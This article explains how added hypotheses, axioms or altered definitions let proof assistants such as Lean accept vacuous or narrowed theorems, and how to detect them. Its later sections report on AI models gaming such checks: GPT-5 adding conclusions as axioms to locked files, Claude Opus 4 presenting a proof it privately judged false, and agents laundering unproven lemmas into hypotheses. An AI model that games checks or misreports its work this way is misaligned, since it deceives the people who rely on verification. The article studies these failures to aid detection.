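# Passing a theorem prover by adding hypotheses, and how to detect vacuous proofs

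## What a proof checker certifies and how added hypotheses can defeat its purpose

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language so that a machine can check every step. The best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them to check whether long arguments are correct, and engineers use them to show that a program meets its specification. AI developers also use them to check large numbers of proofs generated by language models without a human referee. The examples below are in Lean, but most of what follows also applies to Rocq and Isabelle.

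### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A proof assistant's kernel, which is deliberately small, checks whether a proof is valid. The university course text *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* puts Lean's kernel at a couple of thousand lines of code, compared with well over two million in Mathlib, the mathematics library that most Lean proofs use. Errors outside the kernel, including those made by a language model suggesting steps, don't endanger the result because the kernel rechecks the finished proof.

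Here is a complete Lean theorem in three lines:

```
theorem odd_of_prime (p : ℕ)
    (hp : p.Prime) (h : 2 < p) : Odd p :=
  hp.odd_of_ne_two (by omega)
```

The part before `:=` is the statement, which reads: "Let p be a natural number. Suppose that p is prime, and call this fact hp. Suppose that 2 is less than p, and call this fact h. Then p is odd." The proof, after `:=`, cites a Mathlib theorem that a prime other than 2 is odd and uses omega, an automatic procedure for arithmetic, to show that p is not 2.

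The two assumptions in round brackets, hp and h, are hypotheses, which are part of this one theorem's statement. An axiom is a statement declared true without proof, and every later proof may use it. Lean has three standard axioms, which mathematicians regard as harmless, and any author can declare more. A definition gives a name its meaning. The theorem above is about prime and odd numbers only because Mathlib defines `Prime` and `Odd` in the usual way.

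The main appeal of a proof checker is that someone who wants to rely on an accepted theorem can read the statement and skip the proof. No referee could read all 13 million lines of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a length reported in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret announcements of such proofs. But skipping the proof makes it very important to get the statement right. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, acceptance means that the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The chapter distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the first.

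Changing a theorem's hypotheses can let it pass the checker without proving the intended claim. *Lecture 6* takes the claim that every prime above 2 is odd and replaces the condition "2 is less than p" with "p equals 4". No prime equals 4, so Lean accepts a proof that all such primes are odd, and would also accept a proof that they are all even, or negative. A theorem whose hypotheses can never all be true is called vacuous.

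### Why a contradiction proves everything

Vacuous theorems can be proved because any statement Q follows from a statement P and its negation. This is called the principle of explosion, and its usual derivation has four steps.

1. P is true, by assumption.
2. Therefore "P or Q" is true, since an "or" needs only one true side.
3. P is false, by assumption.
4. By step 2 at least one of P and Q is true, and by step 3 it is not P. Therefore Q.

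The argument uses nothing about Q, so Q can be the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* derives the same result differently, by assuming P, not-P and not-Q. These assumptions contain a contradiction, so the rule for negation allows any one of them to be rejected. If not-Q is rejected, then Q is true in classical logic.

Some logicians object that not-Q played no part in the contradiction and so should not be rejected because of it. In the encyclopedia's example, a set of premises about human nature implies both that a hot dog is a sandwich and that it is not, and the question is whether one may then conclude that the economy is sound. Relevance logics generally forbid this inference. A small minority of philosophers, the dialetheists, reject it because they hold that some contradictions are true. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle all permit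 it. Forbidding it would only partly solve the problem, because an author could still assume the conclusion itself, which doesn't require a contradiction.

Deriving an arbitrary statement from a contradiction takes two steps in Lean. Lean has a proposition called `False`, which has no proof, and defines not-P as "P implies `False`". Applying not-P to P therefore gives a proof of `False`, and a built-in rule, `False.elim`, turns a proof of `False` into a proof of anything.

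An added hypothesis can contradict something already provable, even if no other hypothesis conflicts with it. In the forum thread Young (2022), *What lean can't do*, the Lean user Yakov Pechersky posted a lemma with the single hypothesis 1 = 2 and the conclusion 3 = 4. Lean accepts it because arithmetic already supplies the proof that 1 is not 2. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's reference manual gives a subtler example based on parametricity, a principle from programming. It implies roughly that a function defined for lists of every type cannot behave differently depending on what the lists contain. Applying such a function to a list and then changing each entry should therefore give the same result as changing the entries first. Adding this harmless-looking principle as an axiom produces a contradiction, because Lean's standard axioms permit a function that returns the empty list when the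 entries are natural numbers and otherwise returns its input unchanged. If the entry in a one-entry list of some other type is replaced with the natural number 42, applying the function after the replacement gives the empty list, while applying it before gives a list containing 42. The axiom equates the two results, so `False` follows.

Each principle in that example is useful, and a reader could look at both without noticing that they are inconsistent with each other. Lean gives no warning either. According to its manual, Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent.

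### Moving an assumption from an axiom into a hypothesis

Logicians write Γ ⊢ c for "one can prove c from the assumptions in Γ". The deduction theorem is the following equivalence:

Γ, h ⊢ c  if and only if  Γ ⊢ h → c.

In words, one can prove c with the help of an extra assumption h exactly when one can prove, without assuming h, that h implies c. The direction from right to left is easy: given "h implies c" and h, conclude c. For the other direction, take the proof of c from Γ and h and write "h →" in front of every line. The altered lines still need justifying, and there are three cases:

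- If a line s is a logical axiom or belongs to Γ, then s is available anyway, and h → s follows from it.
- If the line is h itself, the altered line is h → h, which is always true.
- If the line s came from earlier lines r and r → s, then the altered versions, h → r and h → (r → s), are already in place, and together they give h → s.

The last line of the altered proof is h → c. In a logic with variables, the simplest form of the theorem requires h to be a complete sentence, such as "every number has property P", not a condition on an unspecified n.

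Proving c from a hypothesis h is equivalent to proving "h implies c", and this is built into Lean's language, where a proof of "h implies c" is a function that takes a proof of h and returns a proof of c. Lean's tutorial *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* moves hypotheses from one side of the colon in a theorem's statement to the other, and Lean displays the same theorem each time.

Suppose one author declares h as an axiom and proves c, while another declares no axiom and proves "h implies c". Both have established the same thing by the same argument, but when a proof assistant lists the axioms each proof depends on, h appears only on the first author's list. In Pechersky's demonstration, Lean reports that his lemma with the hypothesis 1 = 2 uses no axioms. When he instead obtained 1 = 2 with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, the report showed the `sorry`. A referee who accepts any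 proof free of `sorry` and non-standard axioms would therefore reject an assumption declared as an axiom but accept the same assumption written as a hypothesis.

The hypothesis is safer than an axiom in one respect. Anyone who later applies the second author's theorem has to supply a proof of h, and will find out if none exists, whereas an axiom can be used without proof. But this doesn't protect the final theorem of a project, because no later proof applies it. The same weakness arises when a training program bases its reward only on the kernel's verdict.

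### Three failures and one worked example

Suppose someone asks for a proof that a claim c(x) holds for every x of some kind, and instead receives an accepted proof that h(x) implies c(x). The accepted theorem establishes c(x) only when h(x) is true. The extra hypothesis h can spoil the result in three ways.

- *Contradictory hypotheses* can never all be true together, so the theorem covers no cases and is vacuous.
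- A *question-begging hypothesis* states the conclusion, or so nearly states it that the proof adds nothing.
- A *narrowing hypothesis* is true in some cases but excludes others that the request included.

Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n. It looks good for a long time. The values at n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 41, 43, 47 and 53, and every value up to n = 39 is prime. At n = 40 the value is 1681, which is 41², so the claim is false and no correct kernel will accept a proof of it. Lean will accept each of these:

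```
theorem variant_A (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 2 < n) (h₂ : n^2 < 2*n) :
    Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  exfalso; nlinarith

theorem variant_B (h : ∀ m : ℕ, Nat.Prime (m^2 + m + 41))
    (n : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := h n

theorem variant_C (n : ℕ) (h : n < 40) :
    Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) := by
  interval_cases n <;> norm_num
```

Variant A adds the hypotheses that n is greater than 2 and that n² is less than 2n. Each can be true on its own, the first for n = 3 and the second for n = 1. But if n is greater than 2, multiplying both sides by n gives n² greater than 2n, so no number satisfies both. The proof begins with `exfalso`, which replaces the goal with `False`, and a routine for inequalities then proves `False` from the two hypotheses. The proof uses nothing about primes, and it would also work if the conclusion were "n² + n + 41 is divisible by 7".

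Variant B adds the hypothesis that m² + m + 41 is prime for every m, which is the requested claim with a different letter. Its proof, `h n`, applies the hypothesis to n. A less blatant version would assume that no value of m² + m + 41 has a divisor strictly between 1 and itself. That hypothesis doesn't use the word "prime", but it states what "prime" means for numbers greater than 1, so the proof would still need only a line or two to unpack the definition.

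Variant C adds the hypothesis that n is less than 40. The resulting theorem is true and its proof is genuine, since Lean checks that each of the forty values is prime. But the theorem is a poor answer to the original request, which concerned infinitely many numbers.

If the kernel is correct, the hypotheses of any accepted version must fail at n = 40, since the conclusion fails there. Variant C excludes 40 and everything above it, while Variant A excludes every number. Variant B's hypothesis does not mention n, but it is false because it fails at m = 40, so Variant B is both vacuous and question-begging. This overlap is unavoidable whenever the requested claim is false, but it is of limited help to a referee, who usually does not know whether the claim is false. If the claim had been true, Variant B's hypothesis would have been true too, and the theorem would not have been vacuous, but the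 proof would have been just as worthless.

Other sources classify these errors slightly differently. *Lecture 6* distinguishes vacuous statements from over-constrained ones, which prove less than the mathematician claims, and from under-constrained ones, which claim more than is true of the intended object. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) studied language models that translate English premises into Lean axioms and then prove a conclusion from them. The errors they list include inventing an axiom, stating the conclusion as an axiom, and choosing axioms that contradict each other. They call a proof valid if the kernel accepts it and a formalization faithful if its axioms preserve the meaning of the premises, so a proof can be valid even when the formalization is unfaithful. They use the term "formalization gaming" only for unfaithfulness that lets a proof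 compile when a faithful version would not have. This definition concerns outcomes, so one can apply it without deciding what a model intended. All three variants meet it if their author presents them as proofs of the original claim.

### Where the assumption can sit

So far, the extra assumptions have been visible in the theorem's statement. Lean allows them in at least four other places. The table shows the assumption from Variant B, that m² + m + 41 is always prime, in each of these places.

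| Place | Line that carries the assumption | What a reader of the theorem's statement sees |
|---|---|---|
| Declared axiom | `axiom euler (m : ℕ) : Nat.Prime (m^2 + m + 41)` | Nothing; the statement is the requested claim |
| Theorem hypothesis | `(h : ∀ m : ℕ, Nat.Prime (m^2 + m + 41))` | The assumption in full |
| Structure field | `prime : ∀ m : ℕ, Nat.Prime (m^2 + m + 41)`, inside a structure `Setting` | `(S : Setting)` |
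| Type-class instance | The same field, inside a class `Setting` | `[Setting]` |
| Definition | `def Regular : Prop := ∀ m : ℕ, Nat.Prime (m^2 + m + 41)` | `(h : Regular)` |

A structure in Lean is a bundle of data and facts, much as a mathematician's "group" bundles a set, an operation and the laws that the operation obeys. "Let S be a Setting" assumes that all the bundled facts hold, even though it sounds like background. A structure can also contain the contradictory pair from Variant A. For example, one could define a "sample" as a number n together with proofs that n is greater than 2 and that n² is less than 2n, and then prove the claim for every sample, even though no samples exist.

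A type class is a structure that Lean fills in automatically. When a theorem's statement has `[Setting]` in square brackets, Lean searches the library for a declared instance, which is a ready-made structure of that kind. If there is no instance, the theorem still compiles, but it may never apply to anything. *Lecture 6* gives an example from a project that formalized a paper on elementary functions. Two of the project's corollaries depend on a class called `EDLTranscendenceBarrier`, for which it supplies no instance. The project labels them as conditional, so nobody is misled, but the kernel would have accepted them without the label. A declared instance can also cause problems, because instances fix the meaning of ordinary symbols. An author could declare a new instance for the sign `<` on natural numbers under which no number is less than any other. The hypothesis `n < 40` would then look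 the same on the page but never hold.

Restating a narrowing hypothesis directly as an axiom changes its meaning. As a hypothesis, "n is less than 40" is a condition on one n, but the axiom `(n : ℕ) : n < 40` asserts that every natural number is less than 40. This is false and contradicts the library, so everything follows from it. The deduction theorem's restriction to complete sentences guards against this mistake. To use the narrow version as an axiom, an author has to postulate a particular unnamed number below 40 and prove the claim about that number.

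Definitions are the hardest place to search. Nothing in Lean stops an author from defining the rational numbers and calling them the reals, as the Lean developer Mario Carneiro remarked in the thread that Young started; only someone who knows the mathematics can tell. The change may be tiny. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) built a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, without adding any axioms. His statement replaces the exact equation with a difference that cannot drop below zero, as is normal for subtraction on natural numbers in Lean. The pair 3 and 3 then passes for every even target from 6 upwards. Karazoupis checked 999,998 targets and found that the pair was a false witness for all but one of them.

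Such tricks are easy to spot in a short file, but some honest statements are very long. At the time of Xena's post, in November 2026, one draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture rested on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, needs about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, including those of the exceptional "sporadic" groups. Nobody Xena knew claimed to have checked these carefully. The post calls the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That seems fair for mistakes that would make the theorem false, such as leaving a sporadic group off the list, because the proof would then have failed. The proof is much weaker evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem easier to prove, such as letting too many groups onto the list or counting too few as simple,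 because a referee could not detect them from the proof's success.

### Bugs in the checker are a different problem

A kernel sometimes accepts an invalid proof. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), traces the fault to a missing check in how the kernel handles certain nested data types, which let an ill-formed expression through. The developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug. According to the release note (Lean, 2026), the exploit worked even under comparator, the tool Lean recommends for proofs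 from untrusted sources.

De Moura calls this an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory, and the remedy is better kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October the standard distribution included four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked consistency proof that Anthropic's Claude models wrote under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in that kernel's code, but not in the compiler that builds it.

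A better kernel would still accept Variants A, B and C, because all three proofs are valid and a kernel that rejected one would be faulty. Karazoupis ran his misleading Goldbach file through six kernels, and all six correctly accepted it. A proof of `False` with no hypotheses and only the standard axioms points to a broken checker, but n > 2 and n² < 2n contradict each other, so deriving `False` from them is ordinary arithmetic.

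### Extra hypotheses that belong there

A referee can't reject a theorem just because it has more hypotheses than the informal claim, since many such theorems are right and the informal claim was careless. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct, which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The repair is to add hypotheses that a, b and c are positive, which people assume but rarely mention when they state the theorem on a blackboard.

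Functions with restricted domains often raise the same issue. On paper, the formula √x = exp(½ log x) is understood to apply only when x is positive. Lean defines the logarithm for every real number and sets log 0 to 0 by convention. At x = 0 the formula therefore gives exp(0) = 1, but the square root of 0 is 0, so a formal version without the hypothesis x > 0 is false. The three-line theorem about odd primes likewise needs the hypothesis `2 < p`, because 2 is prime and even.

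A surplus hypothesis is harder to notice than a missing one. Leaving out a needed hypothesis usually makes the statement false, so the author fails to prove it and looks for the reason. Adding a surplus one makes the proof easier or leaves it unchanged, and produces no error message. Pressure to get a proof past the kernel therefore pushes an author, human or machine, towards adding hypotheses, a mistake the kernel cannot catch.

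Whether a narrowing hypothesis is a correction or an evasion depends on the request and on how the author reports the result. "The claim fails at n = 40; here is a proof for n below 40" is a good answer to the question about n² + n + 41, but the same Lean file becomes a bad answer under the heading "n² + n + 41 is always prime, checked in Lean". A milder version of this problem appears in the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of these, 290 came with Lean code, and by Xena's count the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and anyone who opens the file can find this out, but a reader who sees only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that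 the kernel had checked the main result.

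## What language models and proving agents have been observed to do

A language model can add hypotheses to a theorem only if it helps write the statement. On most benchmarks, the model receives a finished Lean statement and supplies only the proof. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 635 such proofs, which the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B had released as solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. None contained `sorry` or depended on an unexpected axiom. Only 11 proofs failed the strictest test, all from Kimina, which rely on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

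Models have much more freedom when someone gives them a claim in English, or a whole textbook, and asks for both the formal statement and the proof. A few experiments used short problems with known answers, so the researchers could count failures. Most of the other evidence comes from people who supervised agents for days or months and describe what went wrong without saying how often.

### A controlled test on short logic problems

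Kim and colleagues ran what they call the first systematic evaluation of formalization gaming, in which an unfaithful translation lets a proof compile when it would otherwise fail. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 short reasoning problems in English, 203 from the FOLIO dataset and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. Each problem gives some premises and asks whether a conclusion follows. The prompt's worked example has the premises that the cat is blue and that anyone blue is nice, and the conclusion that the cat is nice.

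The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms, write the conclusion as a theorem, and prove either the theorem or its negation. If it could prove neither, it was supposed to answer "Uncertain". It had three attempts and received Lean's error messages between them. In a problem about blue cats, the model invents every predicate itself, so no library limits its choice of axioms. A proof about primes, by contrast, has to use Mathlib's definition of "prime".

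There were four conditions, and each ran three times.

- *Baseline*: the model chose which answer to prove.
- *Directed*: the prompt named the answer to prove, and the model could report failure instead. Each problem ran once with True as the target and once with False.
- *Nudged*: as in the directed condition, but the prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, and it left out the worked example of a model admitting failure.
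- *Two-stage*: one call wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A second call received this file and the original English, and had to fill in the proof. Its prompt told it not to modify the axioms or the theorem.

Kim and colleagues looked for three signals of an unfaithful formalization: a proof of the wrong answer, proofs of both True and False for the same problem, and, in the two-stage condition, any change to the locked file. The second is a signal because faithful translations of consistent premises cannot yield both proofs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then judged the flagged cases.

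When a model did the whole task in a single call, between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, depending on the model and condition. The models did not usually force a proof. In the directed and nudged conditions, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases, which is reasonable because at least one of the two requests for each problem should have been impossible. In the baseline condition, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct.

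The judge examined 124 wrong answers from these conditions and called the formalization faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from faithful axioms should give the right answer, so some of the 95 presumably reflect wrong labels or ambiguous English in the datasets, and others may be mistranslations that the judge missed. Of the 29 formalizations it called unfaithful, 11 added a common-sense fact that the premises did not state, and only two stated the conclusion as an axiom. The numbers are small, but the hint does seem to have had some effect, since 17 of 49 wrong answers in the nudged condition had unfaithful formalizations, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two.

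In each condition, each model proved both True and False for 7 to 11 FOLIO problems, mostly because seven of the dataset's problems have contradictory premises. In one story, James works in the lab, and James neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. Any conclusion follows from a faithful translation of those premises. After Kim and colleagues removed the faulty problems, zero to four cases remained. Multi-LogiEval gave 3 to 11 cases, some caused by ambiguous questions and some by mistranslation. Overall, the researchers found no evidence of systematic gaming when one call controlled both the translation and the proof.

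### What happened when the axioms were locked

Splitting the work so that a model only fills in a proof did not always stop it from changing the assumptions. In the two-stage condition, GPT-5 added axioms to the locked file in 107 of 909 runs (about 12%), despite the instruction not to. DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms in only two runs.

Two of GPT-5's 107 additions occurred in problems with faulty data. The judge classified the other 105 as follows:

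| What GPT-5 added | Runs |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| A common-sense fact missing from the premises | 17 |
| A fact with no basis in the premises or common sense | 13 |
| An axiom that contradicts the others | 12 |
| Another kind of error | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

More than half of GPT-5's axiom additions were question-begging, and about one in nine made the axioms inconsistent. The additions came from 88 problems, and in 73 of these GPT-5 added an axiom in some runs but not others. On those 73, it needed an average of 2.06 attempts when it added an axiom and 1.31 when it didn't. This is consistent with GPT-5 first trying to prove the theorem as given, then adding an assumption after the attempt fails.

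The additions coincided with more wrong answers. On FOLIO, GPT-5 gave 21 wrong definite answers across three baseline runs and 111 across three two-stage runs. The correct answer was "Uncertain" in 90 of those 111 cases, so neither the theorem nor its negation should have been provable.

The design of the experiment probably encouraged this. About a third of the FOLIO problems can't be proved either way, yet the second call asked the model to replace `sorry` with a valid proof and gave it no way to send back a bad formalization. The model could still answer "Uncertain", but the only example in its prompt showed a successful proof. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the setup may have induced some of the unfaithfulness, so the 12% doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 would do this elsewhere. Still, people often ask coding agents to fill the gaps in a file, and the experiment shows that an instruction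 to leave the assumptions alone is not enough.

These additions were easy to detect, because comparing the two files shows every new axiom. A list of the axioms alone would have been less useful, since every genuine premise was also an axiom.

The "common-sense" rows of the table are the hardest to judge, because a fact that everyone knows may be a fair reading of the premises or an unjustified addition. *Know Your Limits* found the same difficulty in judging whether a statement follows from a contract. Language models often relied on assumptions that the contract did not contain, while automatic logic solvers, which accept only strict consequences, gave more cautious answers. Even with explicit prompting, the models' formal translations left out the assumptions that the argument needed.

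### A mistranslation that escaped detection

DeepSeek-R1's errors occurred earlier, in the translation. One FOLIO problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most in the last Summer Olympics. Deriving the conclusion from the premise requires a rule that if an event was held in a place, whoever won the most medals in that place won the most at that event.

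GPT-5 translated the premise as a fact about a place and the conclusion as a fact about an event. It could not then derive the conclusion, so in the second stage it added it as an axiom. Its final answer was still "Uncertain", and its explanation described the added axiom as illegitimate. A system that checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have recorded a success.

DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as a fact about the last Olympics, so the premise was identical to the conclusion and the proof was trivial. The model had noted in its visible reasoning that this would happen.

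None of the signals could catch this. The final answer, True, agreed with the dataset, so it gave no cause to investigate. The two-stage condition did not require a proof of the opposite. The second call did not need to change the file, because the necessary assumption was already there. The judge also missed the error, and in another case it missed a translation that turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores.

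Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six errors it had missed, along with some false alarms. They checked only a sample of the correct answers, which is where a mistranslation like the Olympic one would appear. "No evidence of systematic gaming" therefore means that gaming was rare when it produced a wrong answer, a pair of opposite proofs or an edited file. The study also covers only two models, both since superseded, on problems a few sentences long. The researchers did not try stronger adversarial prompts or train either model to get proofs accepted, so the results are little evidence of how a model would behave after that kind of training.

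### Who notices inconsistent assumptions?

In the 2025 talk *How LLMs could Fool a Proof Checker*, Gandolfi tested whether Isabelle, Coq (now Rocq) and OpenAI's o1 model (which the talk calls GPT-o1) would detect inconsistent assumptions. The assumptions concerned the probabilities and expectations of a few events or random variables, where contradictions are easy to overlook. A simple example would be to assume that A has probability 0.7, B has probability 0.6, and A and B never happen together. Any two of these can hold, but all three would give "A or B" a probability of 1.3.

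For each of six main examples, Gandolfi asked GPT-o1 to prove one conclusion and then a contrasting one, in the same chat or a new one. If GPT-o1 had still not objected, Gandolfi asked it to look for an inconsistency. The table shows its responses.

| Example | Events or variables | First proof | Contrasting proof, same chat | Contrasting proof, new chat | Asked about inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
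| 1 | 1 | Flagged | – | Flagged | – |
| 2 | 2 | Flagged | – | Flagged | – |
| 3 | 2 | Missed | Flagged | Missed | Flagged |
| 4 | 3 | Missed | Flagged | Missed | Flagged |
| 5 | 4 | Missed | Flagged | Flagged | – |
| 6 | 5 | Varied with the request | Varied with the request | Varied with the request | Flagged |

GPT-o1 flagged the contradictions in examples 1 and 2 at once, the one in example 5 when asked for the contrasting proof, and those in examples 3, 4 and 6 when the prompt raised the possibility of a contradiction. Examples 3 and 4 are the most informative, because GPT-o1 objected when both conclusions appeared in one chat but not when it saw them separately. A referee who receives a single theorem likewise has no contrasting result to arouse suspicion.

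Isabelle and Coq flagged no contradictions when they only verified a submitted proof. When they had to help find the proof steps, contradictions surfaced only occasionally. Of the six examples, a direct search for an inconsistency succeeded on examples 1 and 2 in Coq and on none in Isabelle. An algebraic decision procedure detected the contradiction in each of the first five.

Gandolfi also found that GPT-o1, when told to deceive the checkers, could produce a set of inconsistent assumptions, two opposite conclusions, and code that would lead both Isabelle and Coq to certify either conclusion. The principle of explosion already guarantees that such files exist, but the finding shows that a language model could write them on request. It is not evidence that the model would do so without the instruction.

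Gandolfi presents much less evidence than Kim and colleagues. The only published account appears to be a two-page abstract covering a handful of examples, too few to infer a rate. The abstract says GPT-o1, once alerted, judged inconsistency about as well as human experts, but it gives no figures for the experts.

### Requests to prove something false

Adding a hypothesis helps a prover most when the requested claim is false, because the claim cannot be proved as stated. Researchers have measured how models respond to such requests, mostly using ordinary mathematical prose. *BrokenMath* (2025) altered real problems so that the statement to be proved was false. GPT-5 did best of the models tested but still went along with the false statement 29% of the time.

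*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar test, BrokenArXiv. Its designers take a statement from a research paper's abstract, change it so that it must be false if the original is true, and ask a model to prove it. The model passes if it identifies the statement as false or says that it cannot prove it. In a companion test, the model must write a Lean proof instead, and the designers check it with comparator, which stops the model from altering the meaning of the original statement. A false claim can pass that test only if the checker has a fault.

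Taucher (2025), in the forum thread *System card*, quotes an older example from Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. Asked to prove a hard theorem, the model concluded in its private reasoning that the theorem could not be true, but gave the user a plausible-looking proof without saying so. It also noted in its reasoning that the user planned to run the answer in Lean, and that Lean would not be able to prove a false theorem. This is one episode from an early model, which had been asked about a fixed claim. An agent that can also edit the statement could instead add hypotheses that make it provable.

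### What agents did in long projects

*Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) gives the most detailed account of agents adding hypotheses instead of proving them. Ilin, a mathematician, spent ten days supervising Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while it formalized a new theorem about charged plasma. When the agent reached a difficult lemma, by default it assumed the lemma as a hypothesis of the main theorem. By the fourth day the theorem had 42 hypotheses, most of which the agent should have proved. The usual measures of progress still looked good, because the file compiled and the number of `sorry` placeholders stayed low.

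On the second day, Ilin complained that the agent kept "adding hypotheses that are actually lemmas to be proven", a problem he calls "hypothesis creep". He repeated the complaint on the third day, and eventually added a rule to the agent's standing instructions that an admitted gap is better than an unnecessary hypothesis. The final theorem has 12 hypotheses, each with a clear physical meaning.

Part of the fall from 42 to 12 came from replacing 15 separate hypotheses with a single structure, which shortens the list without removing any assumptions. In Ilin's project the agent later proved that the bundled conditions hold in the physical case, so the final theorem does not assume them. If the agent had stopped after the bundling, the list would have looked just as tidy, but the theorem would still have assumed those conditions.

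The project also shows how hypothesis creep could accidentally produce a vacuous theorem. The agent submitted 220 lemmas to Aristotle, Harmonic's automated prover, which proved 111 and disproved 28. Some of the disproved lemmas lacked a technical condition, and others contained estimates that fail for the force law in question. If the agent had made one of these false lemmas a hypothesis of the main theorem instead of submitting it, the theorem would have applied to no cases, because the hypothesis could never be satisfied.

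The final theorem still had one hypothesis that made it narrower than intended. The theorem was meant to cover smooth functions, but a symbol in its statement meant "analytic" in Mathlib, which is a stronger condition. Neither Ilin nor the agent noticed. Sébastien Gouëzel, a Mathlib maintainer, spotted the error as soon as Ilin announced the result, and said it was in the only line he had checked.

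In *Ripple*, Chen and Huang (2026) describe a much larger project, about 768,000 lines of Lean on computing with chemical reactions. Claude and GPT agents wrote nearly all of it over roughly four months. One way agents produced valid but empty proofs was by adding a hypothesis that quietly assumes the conclusion, which Chen and Huang call "especially common with GPT-5.4-era agents". Agents could also make a theorem empty through its definitions. If the task was to construct A independently and show that it matches B, an agent could define A to be B.

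Chen and Huang give no counts and did not compare their agents on the same tasks, so their remark about GPT-5.4 is an impression, though one formed over months of work. It suggests that the behaviour varies between model generations, but it is not good evidence that later models have stopped doing it.

### Why extra assumptions are easy to miss

The term "hypothesis laundering" appears to come from Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*. They use it when an agent cannot complete a proof step and instead adds the step to the main theorem as an extra hypothesis. When the agent hides the same assumption in a definition or a structure field, they call it "definition drift". Their agents formalized results about large-sample statistics from a standard textbook, and they describe four features of this work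 that contribute to the problem.

- Textbook prose leaves choices open that Lean forces the agent to make. A statement about an integral might hold at every point, with probability one, or only in some average sense. Each reading gives a different theorem, and the agent has to pick one.
- Statistical concepts rest on long chains of definitions. An extra condition several layers down passes silently into every theorem built on top of it.
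- Some objects that Lean requires have no counterpart in the book. One theorem in the textbook speaks of a statistic with added randomness, while the Lean version needs a rule that assigns a probability distribution to each outcome. There is no sentence in the book to compare it with.
- Standard textbooks state the same technical conditions slightly differently. A reviewer who sees an unfamiliar condition may assume that it comes from another book.

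These better explain why a reviewer might miss an added assumption than why an agent adds one. Ilin's account is more useful for explaining the agent's behavior. He describes the avoidance as a rational strategy for an agent that optimizes for successful compilation.

Extra conditions are sometimes needed. One definition that Wei and colleagues formalized uses an integral that the textbook assumes exists. Lean gives the integral a value even when the function is not integrable, so the formal definition needs a separate integrability condition. They used an auditing agent to distinguish needed conditions from unsupported ones by tracing each assumption to the textbook. A separate reviewing agent also caught at least one lemma whose statement had changed from the approved version.

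Reports like these are biased towards cases where someone noticed the added hypotheses, since people who miss them publish the theorem without mentioning them. The agreement between the projects is good evidence that the behaviour is real and recurrent, but it can't be used to estimate how many agent-written theorems are affected.

### An audit of agent-written mathematics

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a measurement. The researchers had Claude agents formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, which Mathlib barely covers. The agents produced complete Lean proofs for 84 of the book's 175 statements, and Lean statements with unfinished proofs for another 12. The researchers then asked a language model whether each Lean statement implies the textbook's version. They also showed the model the surrounding text, so that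 assumptions made earlier in the chapter would not count against the Lean version. They applied the same method to two other agent-written projects, M2F and RepoProver.

| Project | Statements judged | Lean version does not capture the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical methods textbook | 95 | 42% |
| M2F (analysis) | 1,864 | 25% |
| RepoProver (algebraic combinatorics) | 1,438 | 18% |

The only `sorry` placeholders in RepoProver are five deliberate ones for exercises, and it adds no axioms, so the usual checks would have found no problems. Meek and colleagues also tried a method in which one model translated the Lean back into English without seeing the book, and a different model compared the result with the original. The rates were almost the same, at 40%, 26% and 19%.

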